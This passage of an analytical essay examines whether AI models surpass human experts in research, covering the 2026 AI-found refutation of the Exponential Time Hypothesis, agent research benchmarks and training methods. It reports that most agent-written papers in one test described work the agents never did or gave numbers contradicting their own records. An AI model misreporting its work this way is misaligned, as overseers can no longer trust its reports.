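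Two papers are a small sample, and some experts blamed the software around the model more than the model itself. The markers had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher if they favoured ideas close to their own, as the scientists in Evans's study did.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine leading agents on unpublished directions for follow-up research, supplied by scientists at US national laboratories who also listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Each agent wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A program could detect many of these faults by comparing the paper with the logs, so developers may be able to train agents to avoid them. Agents can't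 yet do this research, but poor scientific taste may be only a small part of the reason.

The evaluation group METR also added tasks that need judgement to its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not consider useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

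These results show that models are weaker at open-ended work, but measuring the gap once can't show whether it is growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, one extrapolated from benchmarks and the other based on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is only indirect evidence about the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, because real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides how easy it is to check.

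Todd replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. His strongest example is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and researchers compare those scores with experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years and would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued. That is compatible with METR's finding that models are still behind. Todd also cites a test of research taste, in which a model designs experiments and scores higher for reaching a good result with less computing. Progress on that test sped up around the start of 2026.

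These examples are good evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and code. But they may overstate progress on the least checkable work, because researchers can only plot trends for tasks they can score, and developers can often train on those scores. Todd would accept part of this, since he argues that verifiability is a matter of degree. The philosophy benchmark is also limited because it measures agreement with experts, so a model that reasoned better than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

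Part of the dispute comes from measuring the gap in different ways. Todd estimates that models are a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Suppose the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months for both kinds of work, and that open-ended work is exactly two years behind.

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Difference | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64 hours | 1 hour | 63 hours | 2 years |
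| A year later | 512 hours | 8 hours | 504 hours | 2 years |

The difference between the two kinds of work is eight times larger after a year, but the delay hasn't changed, so open-ended work viewed alone would still show rapid progress. If outcome rewards didn't help with open-ended work and nothing else made up for it, the delay would grow too. Measuring the delay requires testing several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks, marked in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly as models improve.

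## Whether models have passed human experts, and what got them there

Models are easier to compare with people on tasks where a program can check the result, and they now lead on some very hard ones. The Decoder reported that at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the top programming contest for university students, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, though a handful of human contestants got full marks.

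Contests are limited evidence about whether models have passed experts, because the contestants are students working for a few hours on problems with known answers. Open research problems are a harder test. Xu Yue (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that by late October 2026, companies such as OpenAI had solved hundreds of mathematical problems, fast enough to worry some academics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI released 712 papers on October 6 alone.

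In 2022, Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in his papers. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, he admits he didn't imagine that models would find the proofs themselves within five years. His examples include a computer-generated, formally checked proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow.

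### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for 27 years. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on". A setting satisfies the rule if at least one of the three switches is in its named position.

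Trying every setting of $n$ switches takes $2^n$ steps, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100 switches. People had found much better methods. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record in August 2026 as about $1.307^n$, or roughly 425 billion steps for 100 switches. Even with that method, each extra switch multiplied the work by 1.307.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The August record corresponds to $c = 0.386$. The hypothesis allowed for better algorithms, with $c$ at 0.1 or even 0.01, but ruled out any whose exponent per switch keeps shrinking towards zero as the puzzles get bigger.

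The new algorithms have such an exponent. Apart from less important factors, they run in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The table shows how slowly the exponent per switch falls. It uses base-2 logarithms and omits the constant factor hidden in the $O$.

| Number of switches | Exponent per switch, before the constant |
|---|---|
| $2^{16}$ (65,536) | 1.00 |
| $2^{64}$ | 0.75 |
| $2^{256}$ | 0.50 |
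| $2^{1{,}024}$ | 0.31 |
| $2^{65{,}536}$ | 0.06 |

The new algorithms won't solve any practical puzzle faster, because their hidden constants are so large that they only overtake the old ones at enormous sizes. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's version needs more than $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ switches before it beats the older ones, and lowers this to about $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ switches and rules, which no computer could store.

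The result matters for theory. Researchers had shown that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such results in the hundreds, if not thousands. Those results no longer give reason to think the problems are hard, although the problems may still be hard. The paper shows that many of the arguments still hold in a weaker form, based on a 1990 hypothesis that rules out running times such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. The new algorithms are not that fast. Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. It also leaves P versus NP open.

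### How the new algorithm saves work

Anthropic's algorithm counts the settings that satisfy every rule, which also answers whether there are any. Majdoddin's paper and Goenka and Jhanwar (2026), in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, describe its main steps:

1. It divides the rules into groups and makes a table for each group. The table gives a 1 to every setting of the group's switches that satisfies its rules, and a 0 to every other setting.
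2. If a switch appears in two groups, each group gets its own copy. An equality test is 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they don't.
3. The product of all the tables and tests is 1 for a satisfying setting and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these products over all settings is the count.
4. To avoid adding them up one by one, the algorithm rewrites the equality tests as a sum of simpler terms, some positive and some negative. It can then handle the groups in whatever order is cheapest for each term.
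5. It merges groups and repeats the process on the merged groups.

For two copies $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, the equality test is

$$1 - a - b + 2ab.$$

Each of these four terms splits into a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$, so the algorithm can sum the two parts separately and multiply the results. The method works because it rewrites many tests together, which limits the total computation. Rewriting them one at a time would gain nothing, because the number of terms would grow too fast.

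The running time contains a square root because the merging is repeated. Each level of merging squares the number of groups the method can handle, which doubles the logarithm of that number, and also divides the exponent by $\sqrt{2}$. Two levels multiply the logarithm by four and halve the exponent, so the exponent is proportional to one over the square root of the logarithm.

OpenAI's model instead turned the rules into polynomials and recovered the count by interpolation, which means working out a function from its values at chosen points.

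### How much people contributed

Anthropic's provenance statement for *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

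People had supplied the question and much of the mathematics. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, including work on tensor networks, on the computation needed to combine large tables, and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One way to do a step of the method uses the eight-square identity, a nineteenth-century formula closely connected with the octonions. The model can't have copied the whole solution from human text, because no person had found it, but it could have copied many of the parts.

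OpenAI asked outside experts to help people understand its proof. Its October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Ryan Williams of MIT led the effort on 3-SAT and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version "completely unreadable", Xu reports. According to Novaknown, a team spent ten days rewriting it. Both companies' models also produced proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses, which a computer can check. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

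People also simplified the proof quickly. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reprints Mazor and Pass's account, which says that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own and that they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and turn sketches into formal arguments. But they already knew the hypothesis was false, which must have made a proof much easier to find.

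Other results had more human direction from the start. In November, a mathematician employed by Anthropic said he had solved a "Holy Grail" of mathematics with Claude's help, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). In a smaller example, Majdoddin's paper on the size of the 3-SAT puzzles, Claude models searched for and developed the proofs, but Majdoddin chose the research questions and decided which statements to include.

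### Which human levels these results exceed

The 3-SAT algorithm clearly exceeds both what humanity knew and what the best experts had managed on this problem. The people who proposed the hypothesis, and many others, had studied the problem for decades without finding such an algorithm. This doesn't make models better than experts at every part of mathematics. Fortnow still believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

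It is less clear whether the result exceeds what people can recognise. Experts can follow the rewritten proofs, and O'Donnell's version is meant to help them. But even the people who posed the hypothesis couldn't read OpenAI's first version. A rater comparing that version with a polished but wrong proof might well have preferred the wrong one. Lean could still check OpenAI's version, because checking each step doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof. So people can judge the work models have produced, though not always in the time a rater normally gets.

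### What the developers disclose about training

Developers have described some of the methods behind these systems, mostly in general terms. Alexander Wei, a researcher on OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, wrote on X at the time that its score came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing while the model answered, not from methods specific to mathematics contests. He added that Olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, so progress had required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

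That remark matters for the dispute about preferences because, if no program could check the proofs, a judge must have scored them, perhaps another model or a person with marking instructions. Wei didn't say which. Scoring by a judge is closer to preference tuning than to checking proofs in Lean, although a judge looking for errors has a different task from a rater picking a favourite.

Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini model's score to new reinforcement learning techniques, used to train the model on data that included theorem proving, and to the model's ability to explore several solutions in parallel. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about Olympiad questions.

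OpenAI said it used GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model in the ICPC final, and trained neither specifically for the contest. Both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems and the experimental model solved the remaining one. The system therefore relied partly on selecting among solutions at answering time, much like best-of-n with a model as the judge.

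The 2026 results came with less information about what produced them. Anthropic's provenance statement gives the amount of text the model wrote but doesn't describe its training. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on another famous problem. This shows that computing and teamwork contributed, but not how much.

### What could have made the difference

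At least five things could have contributed to these results, and most of the systems used several of them together.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it contributed | Why its share is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The 3-SAT proof draws on many areas of published mathematics | Every one of these models had it |
| Outcome rewards, and related rewards from judges | OpenAI and Google credited reinforcement learning for their 2025 Olympiad scores | Neither published results for the same model without it |
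| Computing at answering time | 14 million tokens for the 3-SAT algorithm | A weaker model might have used the same amount and failed |
| Many agents | OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on one problem | A single agent might have managed it with more time |
| Human guidance | A mathematician worked with Claude on the "Holy Grail" problem | Anthropic reports none for the core 3-SAT algorithm |

The 14 million tokens come to about 10 million words, or a hundred long books, so the model did far more than recall an answer. They equal 1,400 answers of 10,000 tokens each, which is close to the 1,024 attempts that Yue's team gave its base models. If a base model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the algorithm in each answer, at least one of 1,400 tries would succeed about 75% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, that would fall to 0.14%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which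 figure is closer to the truth, and a model that learns from its failed attempts can do much better than either.

The two discoveries on the same day don't show how much each cause contributed either. They make a lucky accident less likely, particularly because the methods differ. But both companies had large base models, long reinforcement learning runs and plenty of computing power, and they may have given their models similar lists of famous problems at about the same time.

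### How the three views fit the evidence

Models first passed people on tasks where a program can check the result, as those who think human preferences impose a ceiling would expect. Karpathy predicted in 2024 that real reinforcement learning could give models a good chance of beating humans, although he had open-ended problems in mind. The successful systems all built on human text, so they don't support Silver's plan to do without pretraining. Wei's statement is a problem for a strict version of the ceiling view. If a judge's scores helped a model write better proofs in 2025, rewards don't have to be independent of judgement to improve a model substantially.

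The idea that a judge can train a model to surpass the judge fits proofs especially well, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. OpenAI's unreadable manuscript is a problem for this idea, though, because human experts can't reward an answer they can't follow. A proof checker, or a model that can work through the answer, has to judge it instead. None of the developers has shown that preference tuning with human raters would have been enough on its own.

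Sceptics about reinforcement learning can point to the 92 references and argue that the base model had already learned the necessary ideas, and that later training made it more likely to combine them. They can add that the base model may already have been able to produce the complete solution, but so rarely that nobody had sampled it. Among smaller models, base versions often did catch up with those trained by reinforcement learning when they got many attempts.

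Like a pass@k result, this reply means little without a stated sampling budget. If Anthropic's base model could find the algorithm with 14 billion tokens, a thousand times what the trained model used, then the sceptics would be right that the base model already had the ability and training let it use that ability with fewer tokens. If it needed $10^{30}$ tokens, calling the solution "within reach" would have no practical meaning. The 3-SAT result makes the second possibility more plausible than it was for AIME problems, since a long original proof requires many good choices in a row, but it doesn't rule out the first.

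### Plain mistakes by strong models

Leading models still make errors that a careful person would avoid. Most of the papers that agents wrote for Welleck's research test failed an integrity check, usually because the papers described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' records.

Models also write in ways that don't suit their readers. In *Reading Messy Proofs*, Fortnow mentions complaints about the writing in OpenAI's 712 papers, but notes that people write messy proofs too. He finds that Claude writes up results better, though it may be worse at proving them than OpenAI's unreleased model.

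Both faults are to be expected from heavy use of outcome rewards. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing a fact correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.05 on average and admitting ignorance scores 0, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would average −0.90 and the model would learn not to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, makes a similar argument. A proof checker likewise gives no credit for clear writing, and R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read when DeepSeek trained it on outcomes alone.

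This is only circumstantial evidence that outcome rewards shaped the models that made the discoveries, since base models also state false things confidently. But the errors are evidence against the simple explanation that greater size has made the models better than experts at everything. Their abilities are uneven, and they are strongest where developers can check the results.

### The experiment that would settle it

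To find out what got the models this far, a developer would have to remove one ingredient at a time, which researchers call an ablation. It could start with the base model behind one of these discoveries and make several versions:

- one with just enough supervised fine-tuning to use Lean and other tools
- one with preference tuning as well, using human raters
- one with outcome rewards in place of the preference tuning
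- one with the same outcome rewards, but starting from a smaller base model

Each version would then work on the same set of problems, with the same tools, the same number of agents and no human help. The set should include many problems that people or models solved only after the base models' training data ended, because a single discovery could be luck. The developer would raise the token budget per problem in stages, from 14 million to perhaps a thousand times that, and use Lean to check the proofs.

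| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The lightly tuned version solves the same problems with 100 times the tokens | Reinforcement learning made discoveries cheaper but didn't supply the ability |
| Only the versions with outcome rewards solve them at any budget | Outcome rewards added something the base model lacked in practice |
| The preference-tuned version does as well as the one with outcome rewards | Human judgement was a good enough teacher, even for new mathematics |
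| The smaller model fails despite the same outcome rewards | Pretraining set how far the later training could go |

More than one of these could be true. For example, if the smaller model and the lightly tuned version of the larger model both fail, then the discoveries needed both a strong base model and outcome rewards.

The experiment would be affordable at the lower budgets. At, say, $50 per million tokens, a run of 14 million tokens would cost $700, so running four versions on 100 problems would cost $280,000. The extra training would probably cost much more. Only the developers can run the experiment properly, because only they have the base models. They would need to use existing base models, since the solutions may be in the training data of models pretrained from now on.
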